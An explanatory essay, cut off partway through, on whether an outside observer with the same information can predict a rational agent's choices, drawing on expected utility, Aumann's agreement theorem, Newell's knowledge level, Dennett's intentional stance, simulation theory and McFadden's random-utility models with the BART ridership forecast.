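# Can an observer with the same environmental information predict a rational agent's choices as well as the agent can?

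## What does it mean for an observer and an agent to have the same information?

Decision theory usually asks what an agent, typically a person, ought to do when the agent cannot be sure what each option will lead to. A different question is whether an outside observer who knows the same facts about the situation can predict the agent's choice as well as the agent can. The answer depends heavily on what counts as "the same facts" and on what counts as predicting "as well".

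On the standard account, a rational agent brings two things to a choice. It has credences, which are degrees of belief expressed as probabilities between 0 and 1, and it has utilities, which are numbers measuring how strongly it prefers one outcome to another. The expected utility of an act is a weighted average. Take each outcome the act might have, multiply its utility by its probability given the act, and add up the results:

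EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

Here A is the act, o runs over the possible outcomes, P_A(o) is the probability of o if the agent does A, and U(o) is its utility. The rational agent picks the act with the highest total, or any of them if several tie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* presents this as a theory of how people should choose, and notes that it often gets wrong what people actually choose. So "rational" here is a substantial stipulation that the agent chooses as the theory prescribes, whether or not many real people do.

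According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision theory*, the usual view is that an agent's beliefs and desires completely determine what it does on a given occasion, though some philosophers dispute this. If the usual view is right, anyone who knew the agent's beliefs and desires could predict what the agent would do.

### Whether to take an umbrella

An agent is going out, and the forecast gives a 0.3 chance of rain. Going without an umbrella is worth 10 to the agent if the day stays dry and 0 if it rains. Carrying one is worth 6 either way, because it keeps the agent dry but is a nuisance.

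| | Rain (0.3) | No rain (0.7) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the umbrella | 0 | 10 | 7 |
| Carry the umbrella | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The agent leaves the umbrella at home. An observer has read the same forecast and knows the same two options, but thinks carrying an umbrella is worth 8 to this agent. The observer compares 8 with 7 and predicts the agent will carry it. The prediction is wrong, although the observer made no mistake about the weather or the arithmetic.

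The observer has the agent's preferences in the right order: staying dry without an umbrella is best, carrying one comes next, and getting wet is worst. But the choice also depends on how far apart the utilities are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with its own umbrella case, in which the chance of rain is 0.6. Utilities of 10, 5 and 0 for the three outcomes favour taking the umbrella, with an expected utility of 5 against 4. Utilities of 8, 4 and 2 rank the outcomes identically but favour leaving it, by 4.4 to 4. The zero and unit of the scale are arbitrary, since multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding a constant to all of them, changes no choice. The observer therefore only needs to know how far up the scale from worst to best the agent places carrying an umbrella, which is six tenths of the way rather than eight tenths.

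How often the mistake causes a wrong prediction depends on the weather. If p is the chance of rain, leaving the umbrella scores 10(1 − p), so the agent leaves it whenever p is below 0.4. The mistaken observer expects this only when p is below 0.2. The observer is wrong when p is between 0.2 and 0.4 and right otherwise, so the error might never show over a dry summer.

### Four things that can be equal or unequal

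People tend to conflate several things under "the same information", and the example contains most of them. The observer and the agent can have the same or different facts about the environment, facts about the agent, and computing power and time. A less obvious difference is whether the prediction can reach the agent before it acts.

Environmental information covers the options, the possible outcomes and the evidence about them. Two people who share all of this have information symmetry. This is harder to achieve than it sounds, because people can understand the same sentence differently. Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, surveyed 750 people in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York about what such a forecast means. Meteorologists mean that rain falls on three in ten of the days that follow weather like today's. Two thirds of the New Yorkers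 chose this reading. In the four European cities, the most common reading was that it would rain for 30% of the time, and other people thought it would rain in 30% of the region. On either of those two readings some rain is certain, so an agent and an observer could see the same forecast and have credences of 0.3 and 1 that it will rain. The effect on behaviour seems to have been small. The respondents also named the chance of rain at which they would take an umbrella on an hour's errand, and the average was 55.9% among those with the meteorologists' reading, 53.5% among those who thought of time and 50.6% among those who thought of region.

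The facts about an agent are its goals, its beliefs and its decision procedure, which is how it gets from goals and information to an act. The observer in the umbrella example didn't know one of the agent's goals. An observer could also be wrong about a belief. If the agent distrusts the forecaster and puts the chance of rain at 0.5, leaving the umbrella scores only 5, so the agent carries it. The forecast is part of the environment, but the agent's credence in rain is a fact about the agent, which the observer has to infer. At a forecast of exactly 0.4, the two acts tie at an expected utility of 6, so predicting the choice requires knowing how the agent's decision procedure breaks ties.

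The economist John Harsanyi built this division into game theory. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, listed three ways players can lack information. They may not know which physical outcome their combined acts will produce, which acts are open to whom, or what utilities the players attach to the outcomes. He then grouped everything particular to a player, including its payoffs and beliefs, under the player's "type". Players know their own type but generally not anyone else's. He noted that other players may be sure that someone prefers more money to less without knowing how much risk that person would take to get it, which is the position of the umbrella observer.

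Whether a fact is about the environment or the agent depends partly on how it is described. Harsanyi gives the example of an army that doesn't know how many guns the enemy has. This can be described as ignorance of how much damage the enemy would do by firing half its guns, or of whether the enemy is able to fire a thousand of them. In a related example from 1738, Daniel Bernoulli considers a lottery ticket that gives an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. A rich man can sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for it but a pauper cannot, even if both know everything about the lottery. They differ in how much the money is worth to them, which is a fact about the agent.

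There is an argument that an observer with the same information as an agent could work out the agent's credences without being told them. Harsanyi held that people who have always received exactly the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) reports this view and proves a theorem that draws on it. If two people start from the same prior probabilities, and their present credences in some event are common knowledge between them, then those credences are equal. In Aumann's example, two people start out treating every possible bias of a coin as equally likely, and each tosses it once in private. One sees heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other sees tails and puts it at 1/3. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

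A fact is common knowledge between two people when both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), every student in a class has heard that the instructor will be late, but each thinks that nobody else has heard. The fact becomes common knowledge once one student says it aloud. Information symmetry doesn't require common knowledge. An observer can read the weather forecast over the agent's shoulder and predict whether the agent will take an umbrella, without the agent ever knowing that anyone is there. Common knowledge becomes important when the agent's best act depends on what other people expect, as when a couple lose each other in a department store and each must guess where the other expects them to go.

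The argument from shared information to shared credences is weaker than it may seem. It assumes that people have always had the same information, which is far more than sharing one morning's forecast. Lederman's *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* also identifies four assumptions that Aumann's proof uses but his statement of the theorem omits. Two of these are that the people have common knowledge of which prior they share and of how each revises it. In any case, no similar argument is available for utilities if they measure the agent's own preferences, as is usually assumed. The philosopher John Broome instead takes them to measure how good the outcomes objectively are. If he is right, an observer with sound judgement about the good would have rather less to find out about the agent.

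An observer who has every relevant fact may still lack the computing power or time to predict the agent's choice. The umbrella decision takes one line of arithmetic, but a van driver with thirty deliveries can make the stops in more than 10^32 different orders. The observer may have the same map and know that the driver wants only the shortest round. If the driver has a good routing program and the observer has a pencil, the observer still can't predict where the van will turn next. Aumann allowed for a milder form of this inequality when he suggested that people who respect one another may go on disagreeing because each suspects the other of systematic errors in calculating.

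The remaining difference between the observer and the agent depends on whether the agent hears the prediction, since a prediction it hears becomes part of its situation and can change its choice. Suppose the mistaken observer announces, "You'll carry the umbrella," and the agent takes this as a sign that the observer has seen a newer and worse forecast. The agent's credence in rain rises above 0.4, so it takes the umbrella, and a prediction that would have been false comes true because the observer announced it. An agent that enjoys proving the observer wrong might instead do the opposite of what it hears.

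### What "as well as" can mean

The simplest measure over many mornings is the share of choices that someone predicts correctly, but it has to be compared with a baseline. If the agent leaves the umbrella behind on eight mornings in ten, an observer who predicts "leave" every day is right 80% of the time without looking at a forecast, so an observer must beat 80% to show any insight into the agent's choices.

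A finer measure uses the probabilities a forecaster states. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, review the formulas statisticians use for this. The Brier score is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability that the agent leaves the umbrella, and y is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Two forecasters can be compared by their average scores over the same events, where lower is better.

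Both scores are "strictly proper", which means that a forecaster who wants the smallest expected penalty can do no better than state its real credence. For the Brier score the proof is short. If the forecaster's credence is q and it states p, the penalty it should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

and this is smallest when p = q. Take the agent who leaves the umbrella on eight mornings in ten. An observer who says 0.8 every day averages 0.16. One who says 1 every day has the same share of hits and averages 0.2, and under the logarithmic score its penalty is infinite the first time the agent carries the umbrella. Honesty cannot remove the term q(1 − q), which is the whole of the 0.16. Better information can. An observer with the day's forecast and the agent's true utilities could say 1 on some mornings and 0 on others, and average nothing at all.

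Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper scores can rank two imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. Anyone who claims that an observer predicts "as well as" the agent should therefore specify the score.

For a fair comparison, the observer and the agent must also make their predictions at the same time, before the agent has decided. Suppose the agent decides at 8:00 to leave the house and leaves at 8:05. At 8:01 it can say with near certainty what it will do, but it is only reporting a decision it has already made. An observer who has to predict the night before has a much harder task, and if it does worse, that is mainly because of the difference in timing.

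Hansson (2017), in *Uncertainty and Control*, distinguishes epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge, from agentive uncertainty, which comes from not yet having used one's power to decide. The observer has no decision to make about the umbrella, so all of its uncertainty is epistemic. The undecided agent may have both kinds, and can end the agentive kind at any time by deciding. But deciding may not count as predicting. Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, observes that predicting you will lose a match is different from deciding to throw it, though either one leaves you expecting to lose.

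### A weak and a strong form of the question

In the weak form of the question, the observer has only the agent's environmental information. An observer with the right forecast but the wrong utilities can predict the wrong act in the umbrella example, though the same observer predicts correctly when the forecast is 0.05 or 0.9. The question is therefore when the situation alone determines the rational choice, and how much the observer must assume about the agent's goals when it doesn't.

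The strong form, full symmetry, adds the same facts about the agent: its utilities, credences and decision procedure, including how it breaks ties. The computer scientist Allen Newell described an observer with less information, who predicts from an agent's goals and knowledge alone, without a model of its inner workings. Under full symmetry, the umbrella observer computes 7 against 6 and predicts correctly. If the agent still has an advantage in some other case, it must come from computing power or time, the effect of the prediction on the agent, or something about being the one who has to choose that no list of facts supplies.

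## When is knowledge of the situation enough to predict a rational choice?

People regularly predict one another's choices without knowing how the other person's brain produces them. Allen Newell thought this was possible because a rational agent's inner workings often make no difference to what it does. In *The Knowledge Level* (1980), his presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, he argued that an observer can predict an agent from its knowledge, goals and abilities. If he was right, an observer who already has the agent's environmental information needs little more than the agent's goals. This is the best argument that an observer can predict the agent's choices as well as the agent can.

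### Newell's observer and agent

Engineers describe the same computer at several levels, as circuits carrying voltages, as registers holding strings of bits, and as a program working on symbols. A programmer can predict what a program will print without knowing anything about the voltages. Newell proposed a further level above the program, at which the machine (or a person) is an agent with knowledge, goals and possible actions. One law, which he called the principle of rationality, connects the agent's knowledge and goals to its actions. If an agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action.

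The law specifies no mechanism. Newell compared it to Fermat's principle in optics, which derives a light ray's path from the fact that light takes the quickest route. Unlike Fermat's principle, Newell's law has no built-in notion of a best option and only requires the agent to connect an action to a goal.

Newell illustrated the idea with a diagram of an observer and an agent. The agent has knowledge K and goals G. Physically, it has a symbol system S, an arrangement of stored symbols and processes that lets it act as if it had K and G. The observer knows K and G and can see the environment and the available actions for itself. It uses its own symbol system, S′, to calculate what an agent with K and G would do. S and S′ may work differently. For example, one person may add a column of numbers from the top and another from the bottom, and each can still predict the total the other will write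 down.

The observer can't list everything in K. In Newell's chess example, a player who wants to win might need to know whether the queen can take a pawn, whether it could do so next move, whether it could if the bishop moved, and so on, and the observer can't tell where the list ends. But the observer can look at the board and work out new facts as the prediction requires them, so access to the same environment is more useful than a list of facts.

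Newell uses this to explain how prediction works in practice. The observer takes on the agent's goals, attends to the environment they share, and works out what it would do itself, then notes that act instead of carrying it out. It doesn't need a theory of how the agent thinks, but it must be able to reason from goals that are not its own. Newell thought this was "not a completely trivial cognitive accomplishment", citing Jean Piaget's work on egocentrism in children.

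Newell conceded that nobody can predict an agent without knowing something about it. An observer can learn much of what an agent knows about its surroundings by looking at them, but the agent's goals are internal. Newell thought this was manageable because goals are fairly stable, so an observer can infer them from past behaviour, and because adults can sometimes say what they want. Strictly, then, his answer to the weak form of the question is no, because environmental information alone isn't enough. But goals carry over between situations, so an observer who learned in June how much an agent dislikes carrying an umbrella can use that to predict its choice in October, unless the choice also depends on a preference the agent has never shown.

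Brafman and Tennenholtz's *Action Prediction Using a Mental-Level Model* works through a case in which the observer has to infer the agent's beliefs. A robot is looking for a can that is at A, B or C, and can recognise it from two metres away. The robot's utility is 30 minus the number of metres it travels to the can. A plan to travel 11 metres to A and then 4 metres further to B therefore has a utility of 19 if the can is at A and 15 if it is at B. The observer knows this and knows that the robot picks the plan with the best worst case, but doesn't know where the robot thinks the can might be.

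The observer watches the robot set off towards the left. A robot that believed the can was in one particular place would have headed straight there, and a robot considering all three places would have kept to the middle. The observer concludes that the robot believes the can is at A or B, and predicts that it will hold its course until it can see which. If the robot then sees the can at B, the observer updates the beliefs it has ascribed to the robot and predicts a turn to the right. The observer never looks at the robot's program, but it knows much more than the facts about the room, because it starts with the robot's exact utilities and its rule for choosing under uncertainty.

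One worry is that Newell's method can't fail, because he defined knowledge as whatever an observer can ascribe to an agent so that the principle of rationality yields its behaviour, and an ingenious observer can make almost any behaviour look rational afterwards. Dietterich's *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Learning Programs* describes an agent called Garfield who walks to the refrigerator and eats a plate of lasagne, a meat loaf and a carton of milk. He may be hungry, want to weigh as much as possible, or believe that the refrigerator will explode unless he empties it.

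All three explanations fit what Garfield has done, but they lead to different predictions about what he will do next. If Garfield wants to gain weight, he will eat when he isn't hungry, but if he fears an explosion, he has no reason to cross the room for another plate of lasagne. So the method can fail, but only on choices the observer hasn't yet seen. Until it sees them, the observer has to pick the most plausible explanation, and Dietterich points out that it uses its own knowledge to do so.

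### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett had arrived at nearly the same method, and Newell thought they were both describing the same class of systems. Dennett called it the intentional stance, and contrasted it with predicting a thing's behavior from its physics or from its design, as when someone uses an alarm clock's setting to predict when it will ring. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) explains that the observer first decides to treat the system as a rational agent. The observer then works out what the agent ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, and what it ought to want. Finally, the observer predicts that the agent will act to get what it wants in light of what it believes.

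Dennett relies on the situation even more than Newell does. He assumes that the agent believes every truth that bears on its interests and that its experience has made available. For desires, he starts with those that nearly everyone has, including survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain. An observer can therefore predict that a stranger will step out of the path of a lorry without inferring any goals from the stranger's past. This approach is much less useful for predicting specific wants. Dennett asks how anyone could begin to ascribe a desire for a two-egg mushroom omelette, French bread and a half bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy to a person who hadn't asked for them.

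To show how much the stance can achieve, Dennett imagines a contest between a human and a Martian who can predict events on Earth from the motions of particles. Both watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone. She says the caller is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, and asks him to pick up a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive within an hour carrying two people, one of them with a bottle. The Martian predicts the same, but only after calculating, among much else, how the car will brake at an intersection five miles away to avoid hitting another car. The caller could hardly have predicted his arrival better than the human did, since he didn't know about the other car either.

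The human's prediction succeeds partly because it leaves out details such as which wine the caller will buy and which hand he will carry it in. Dennett accepts that the intentional stance can't predict exactly which shares a trader will buy and sell, though it may give great confidence that the trader won't buy utilities today. In chess, he estimates that perhaps half a dozen of the legal moves in a typical position have any merit. Suppose there are thirty legal moves, and the player always chooses one of six sensible ones. An observer who spreads its probability evenly over all thirty has a logarithmic penalty of about 3.4, while one who spreads it evenly over the six has a penalty of about 1.8. A player who has settled on a move can do better still. Whether the observer predicts as well as the agent can therefore depend on how finely the question divides the possible acts.

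There is some disagreement about whether such a description captures something real. Newell held that the knowledge level exists in the same sense as the other levels of a computer, and read Dennett as saying that his stances depend on the observer. Dennett says in *True Believers* that an observer can choose whether to adopt the stance, but that whether it succeeds is an objective fact. He therefore excludes the lectern in his lecture room. One could credit it with a desire to stay at the centre of the civilised world, but this would not improve predictions, because everyone already knew that it would stay where it was.

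### Using oneself as the model

Newell's method of taking on another agent's goals reappears in the philosophy of mind as simulation theory. Robert Gordon and Jane Heal introduced it independently in 1986 to explain how people understand each other. Davies (1994), in *The Mental Simulation Debate*, contrasts it with the more established view that people apply a theory of psychology, much as speakers apply a grammar without being able to state it. Heal (2009), in *Replication and Functionalism*, first published in 1986, finds it much more plausible that people replicate one another's thinking.

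The encyclopedia entry *Simulation Theory* describes how I can predict your decision. I pretend to have your goals and beliefs, feed them into my own decision-making system, let it reach a pretend decision, and predict that you will decide the same. The system runs "off-line", so I don't act on the result.

Gordon's example, which Davies quotes, starts with a person predicting their own behaviour. The person imagines hearing footsteps in the basement and asks, "What shall I do now?" The footsteps are imaginary, but the answer depends partly on the person's real fear of an intruder and real knowledge that nobody else should be in the house. Gordon then extends the method to other people by adjusting for the relevant differences between them and oneself. This suggests that an agent predicting what it would do in a hypothetical situation uses a method that observers can also use. The agent has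 fewer adjustments to make because it already has the right goals and decision procedure.

Another simulation theorist, Alvin Goldman, stated that a simulation will reach the same result as its target if it starts from the same or equivalent mental states and runs through the same process. This is close to what full symmetry requires, except that Goldman's observer doesn't need to know the agent's decision procedure, as long as it has the same one. For example, two people who both habitually break ties in favour of the familiar option can predict each other's choices in a tie, even if neither has noticed the habit.

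An observer can get the starting states wrong by knowing more than the agent. In a well-known test designed by Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner, a puppet called Maxi puts his chocolate in a box and goes out to play, and his mother moves it to the cupboard. Five-year-olds say that Maxi will look in the box. Children between three and four say that he will look in the cupboard, where they would look themselves. They have all of Maxi's information, but they also know that the chocolate was moved, and this leads them to the wrong prediction. Davies judges that both simulation and theory can explain these results, so the test doesn't show which of them people use. It does show that a better-informed observer must work out what the agent would do without the extra information.

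Dennett objected that simulation is really theorising. If I make believe that I am a suspension bridge and wonder what I will do when the wind blows, whatever comes to mind can only come from what I know about bridges. This seems right about bridges, which share no decision-making process that a person could run, but two people may share one. Heal (1994) considers a different threat to the distinction between simulation and theorising. If some theory would give the same successful predictions as a simulator, perhaps the simulator should count as having that theory. Who is right hardly matters for the accuracy of a prediction, but an observer needs facts about how the agent thinks in order to theorise, and a mind that works in a similar way in order to simulate.

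The chapter *Folk Psychology* notes that Heal's version of simulation theory applies best to predicting how another person will handle an intellectual problem. Stipulating that the agent is rational helps here, since two rational agents with the same premises should find the same conclusions acceptable. People predict a choice less reliably when it depends on hunger or anger that they don't feel at the time.

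### What agreement about probabilities adds

To predict a choice under uncertainty, the observer also needs to know the agent's credences. Aumann's agreement theorem appears to help, since it shows that people with a common prior can't hold different credences once those credences are common knowledge.

Suppose someone tosses two fair coins and shows one to the agent and the other to the observer. The agent can buy a ticket for 4 that pays 10 if the coins match, and it values money in proportion to the amount. The agent sees heads and the observer sees tails. Each has a credence of 1/2 that the coins match, whichever side it sees. Each can work this out about the other, so their credences are common knowledge and, as the theorem requires, equal. The observer calculates that the ticket has an expected value of 5 to the agent and correctly predicts that the agent will buy it.

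The observer predicts the choice correctly here without the agent's information because it knows the agent's credence. If it saw both coins, it would know that they don't match and that the ticket is worthless. It would then have to set that knowledge aside, like the five-year-olds, to avoid wrongly predicting that the agent will refuse.

But the observer can't use the theorem to find out the agent's credence, because the theorem assumes that both credences are already common knowledge. In the example, the observer worked out the agent's credence from their shared prior, the way the agent saw its coin land, and the assumption that the agent revises its credences correctly. The theorem is more useful for diagnosing disagreement. Suppose an agent and an observer openly tell each other that they put the chance of rain at 0.5 and 0.3, and neither changes their estimate however long they keep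 comparing figures. Given the proof's other assumptions, they must have started from different priors. The difference between them then includes a fact about the agent that the observer can't learn from weather reports.

### When several acts are equally good, or goals conflict

Newell acknowledged that his principle of rationality does not always predict a single action. If two actions lead to the same goal, the agent has reason to take either, so the observer can predict only that it will take one of them. Dietterich's Garfield, for example, might find himself among several full refrigerators. Newell added a second principle, that an agent with two goals prefers an action that serves both, and this resolves many ties. If Garfield also wants to save effort, he will open the nearest refrigerator. But sometimes no action serves both goals. Garfield wants to eat and also to sleep as much as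 possible, and the principle of rationality does not determine which he will do first.

An obvious remedy is to add preferences between goals, and expected values where outcomes are uncertain. Newell acknowledged that decision theorists and game theorists had developed this approach extensively, but he denied that it yields a principle that always determines the action. If we give an agent complete preferences over every combination of outcomes, as in expected utility theory, only exact ties remain undecided. Newell thought doing so "abandons the enterprise", because the preferences specify the choice directly and the agent's knowledge of how to reach its goals no longer explains it.

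That seems too harsh as a point about prediction. In the umbrella example, an observer who has a single number for how the agent rates carrying an umbrella can predict its choice at every chance of rain except the one where the two options tie. But Newell was right that the observer needs a source for such numbers, and that a real agent may not have them.

His example of an agent who may not have them comes from Frank Stockton's story *The Lady, or the Tiger?* A king puts his daughter's lover on trial by making him choose between two identical doors. Behind one is a tiger that will kill him, and behind the other a lady he will marry. The princess finds out which is which, and also learns that the lady is her chief rival in beauty. At the trial she nods towards one door, and her lover opens it without hesitating. Stockton ends the story by asking the reader which came out.

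Newell argued that an observer who knew everything the princess knew still couldn't say which door she chose. She wants her lover to live but doesn't want to lose him to her rival, and there may be no higher principle that reconciles the two. "The dilemma belongs to the princess," he wrote, not to the scientist describing her. He called the knowledge level "radically incomplete" because whole ranges of behaviour may be predictable only from a description of the agent's internal processes. Someone's knowledge and goals are a good guide to whether they can find their own bedroom, but a poor guide to whether they will remember a telephone number they have just looked up or see every consequence of a set of axioms. *Exploring the Reality of the Knowledge Level* (Young and West, 2018) adds that an observer can predict that a person who knows the answer to a question will be able to give it, but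 how long they take depends on how their memory works.

These limits affect the agent as well as the observer. Suppose Garfield stands between two equally full and equally distant refrigerators, and has a habit he has never noticed of always opening the left one. If he tries to predict his choice from his goals and what he knows, he will find no reason to favour either, and should give each a probability of 1/2. An observer who has seen him do this ten times will correctly predict the left one. The observer predicts better because they have learned a fact about Garfield's decision procedure that he doesn't know.

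If a random process such as a coin toss breaks the tie, neither the observer nor the agent can do better than to give each option a probability of 1/2, for an average Brier score of 0.25. An observer who relies on simulation can easily do worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if simulating someone meant making a decision in their place, it would always yield a definite prediction. An observer who imagined standing in front of the refrigerators, picked one and predicted it with certainty would be wrong half the time, for an average score of 0.5. According to the encyclopedia, people commonly regard several possible acts as unsurprising, and this serves them better in a tie.

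The princess is a harder case. Her love and her jealousy may already have definite strengths, with one outweighing the other, although she hasn't yet realised it. She may then be better placed than an observer to find this out in advance, but an observer who knew both strengths could predict her choice too. Alternatively, nothing may determine her choice until she makes it. Dennett allows for something similar when people hold contradictory beliefs or deceive themselves. He thinks there may then be no fact about exactly which beliefs and desires they have, so even a perfect observer would have nothing further to discover. If the princess's choice is undetermined in this way, she too would have nothing further to discover by looking into her own mind on the night before the trial.

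The lover in the story is also an observer. He had to predict which door the princess would choose for him, and he staked his life on the prediction. If nothing settled her choice before she made it, then until that point she had no better grounds than he did for predicting it. Her advantage began when she decided, because she then knew which door she would indicate, while he had to wait for her nod.

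## What does the agent know that the observer must infer?

The lover in Stockton's story knew the princess well and still had to guess how her love compared with her jealousy. Economists who forecast how people will travel, shop or work face this problem with thousands of strangers. They can list each person's options and record a few facts such as age and income, but they can't see how much the person likes each option. They usually treat whatever they can't see as random and predict the probability that the person will choose each option.

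In the umbrella example, leaving the umbrella is worth 7 when the chance of rain is 0.3, so people leave it if carrying one is worth less than 7 to them. Suppose an observer doesn't know what carrying an umbrella is worth to a particular passer-by, but knows that the values across the town are spread evenly from 4 to 9. Three fifths of the townspeople fall below 7, so the observer should assign a probability of 0.6 to the passer-by leaving the umbrella at home. If the chance of rain drops to 0.2, leaving is worth 8 and the probability rises to 0.8. Nobody in the town is choosing at random, so these probabilities come entirely from the observer's ignorance of what carrying an umbrella is worth to each person.

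### Random utility

The economist Daniel McFadden built this idea into a general method, for which he shared the Nobel prize in economics in 2000. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000) describes the model. The utility of option i to a particular person is

U(i) = V(i) + e(i)

V(i) is the same for everyone who shares the characteristics the observer has recorded, and e(i) is whatever else the option is worth to this person in particular. The person chooses the option with the highest U. The observer can estimate V from the choices of many similar people but can't see e, and so treats it as a random draw. With two options, A and B, the person chooses A when V(A) + e(A) is at least V(B) + e(B). The observer's probability for A is therefore

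P(A) = Pr[e(B) − e(A) ≤ V(A) − V(B)]

To turn this into a number, the observer has to assume something about e. McFadden assumed that the e terms for different options are independent of each other and follow the type I extreme-value distribution, in which the probability of a value below x is exp(−exp(−x)). This looks like a bell curve with a longer tail on the right, and its main attraction is that it makes the mathematics easy. Write d for V(A) − V(B). If e(A) equals x, the person chooses A as long as e(B) is below x + d, which has probability exp(−exp(−(x + d))). Averaging this over all the values x might take, and substituting t for exp(−x), gives

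P(A) = ∫₀^∞ exp(−t) × exp(−t × exp(−d)) dt = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

The same assumption yields the logit formula for any number of options:

P(i) = exp(V(i)) / Σ exp(V(j))

where the sum runs over all the options, including i.

If V is 1 higher for A than for B, the observer gives A a probability of 1/(1 + 0.368), or about 0.73. Over many such choices, the observer's best strategy is to predict A every time, which will be right about 73% of the time. If it instead states a probability of 0.73 each time, it will average about 0.20 on the Brier score and 0.58 on the logarithmic score. An agent who knows both e terms can tell which U is larger, so it can predict its choice every time and score a perfect 0 on both. This advantage comes entirely from knowing e, since the observer can do the arithmetic equally well.

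The size of the agent's advantage depends on how much e varies. The full formula multiplies every V by a number inversely proportional to the standard deviation of e. If e varied only a third as much, the same difference of 1 in V would give A a probability of 0.95. As the variation shrinks towards zero, the observer's predictions become as good as the agent's.

### Where the unseen part comes from

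Some of e comes from gaps in the observer's environmental information. A commuter may know something the forecaster doesn't, such as that the heating on the 7:40 bus is broken. Giving both the same information would remove this difference, but other sources of e would remain. McFadden (2001), in *Decisiones económicas*, the Spanish text of his Nobel lecture, attributes the randomness to unseen differences in people's tastes and experience, as well as in what they know about the options.

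People also perceive the same facts differently. In *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models*, McFadden (2002) observes that drivers respond more strongly to parking charges than to the wear on their cars, although both cost them money. An observer who correctly adds up the cost of a trip may therefore be using a different figure from the one the driver acts on.

It is less clear whether the agent always knows e. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, the psychologists who first developed such models thought individual choice was itself probabilistic. McFadden treated choice as fully determined and attributed the randomness only to what the analyst doesn't know. Harsanyi explained apparently random play in games similarly. *Revealed Stochastic Preference* (2018) notes that a random utility could reflect either variation in one person's judgement or unseen differences between people.

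Suppose 73 out of every 100 commuters take the train each morning. It could be that the same 73 always take it and the other 27 never do, or that each of the 100 has a 73% chance of taking it on any given morning, depending on how they feel when they get up. The difference matters little to a railway company selling tickets. But in the first case, each commuter can predict their own choice perfectly, and so can an observer who has seen them travel once. In the second, even a commuter who knows their own habits can't predict their choice the night before with more than 73% accuracy.

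The observer can also be wrong about how the e terms for different options are related. Suppose half of a town's commuters drive and half take a red bus, and the bus company then paints half of its buses blue. The logit formula treats the blue bus as a third option with its own independent e, so it gives driving, the red bus and the blue bus a probability of 1/3 each. But about half of the commuters will surely go on driving, because someone who dislikes the red bus for reasons the observer can't see will dislike the blue one for the same reasons. McFadden knew about this problem and developed more general models that allow the e terms to be correlated.

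### The San Francisco forecast

McFadden tested his method on Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART), an electric railway then under construction around San Francisco. His team surveyed travellers in 1972 and 1973 and interviewed the same people again in 1975, after BART had started running. From the earlier trips, the team estimated how much people cared about things like cost and travel time. It then used these estimates to predict how likely each person was to take BART once it opened.

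The official 1973 forecast was that BART would carry about 15% of work trips. McFadden's team forecast 6.3%, and the actual figure in 1975 was 6.2%. His Nobel lecture gives the results for 631 commuters, which can be used to calculate the probability the model assigned to each group's actual choice.

| | Forecast share | Actual share | Number who chose it | Average probability the model gave them of choosing it |
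|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 55.8% | 59.9% | 378 | 67% |
| Carpool | 22.9% | 21.7% | 137 | 28% |
| Bus | 14.9% | 12.2% | 77 | 56% |
| BART | 6.3% | 6.2% | 39 | 29% |

The predicted probabilities of taking BART add up to 40.0 riders, and 39 people rode. But those 39 account for only 11.2 of the expected 40. The other 28.8 come from small probabilities spread over the 592 people who travelled some other way. The model partly distinguished the two groups, giving the eventual riders an average probability of 29% and everyone else about 5%. Even so, it predicted that the eventual riders were almost as likely to join a carpool, at 28%, as to take BART.

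The forecast of the total was so much better because individual errors cancel out. Some commuters may take the train because they like trains, while others avoid it because they dislike them, and the observer can't tell the two groups apart from the data. If the probabilities are right and people decide independently, the number of riders among 631 commuters will typically be within about six of the forecast. Among 100,000 similar commuters, the forecast share of riders will typically be off by less than a tenth of a percentage point, although the observer is no better at predicting any one commuter's choice.

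Mistakes in V don't cancel out, because they affect everyone in the same direction. McFadden put the standard error of the BART forecast at 2.5 percentage points and said that his team had been lucky to come so close. He also admitted that they were partly "right for the wrong reasons", because they had overestimated how far people would walk to public transport and how many would take the bus.

Aggregation only helps an observer whose picture of the typical person is roughly right. Other forecasts were less accurate. BART's own initial forecast for 1975 was 258,500 riders, about twice the actual 131,400 (ACCESS Magazine, 2016). In 1989, Don Pickrell compared forecasts with actual ridership for ten federally funded American rail projects and found that the forecasts were too high by an average of 65% (according to Voulgaris, 2019).

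A commuter in 1973 might have had some special insight into their own future trips, but would have had none into BART's share of the traffic. McFadden says that forecasters have since learned to ask people what they would do in carefully described hypothetical situations, and that this greatly improves forecasts of demand for new products. So agents know something useful about e in advance, and the observer can learn some of it by asking.

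### What past choices reveal

An observer who can't ask the agent what it prefers can still infer its preferences from its past choices. In 1948, the economist Paul Samuelson set out a theory of consumption based on what he called revealed preference. A shopper who buys one basket of goods when they could have afforded another reveals that they prefer the first.

This can expose inconsistencies. Suppose apples cost 1 and pears cost 2 on Monday, and a shopper spends 10 on two apples and four pears. Four apples and two pears would have cost only 8, so the shopper seems to prefer the basket with more pears. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and the shopper spends 10 on four apples and two pears, although Monday's basket would now cost 8. If the shopper always prefers more fruit to less, no single set of preferences can explain both purchases.

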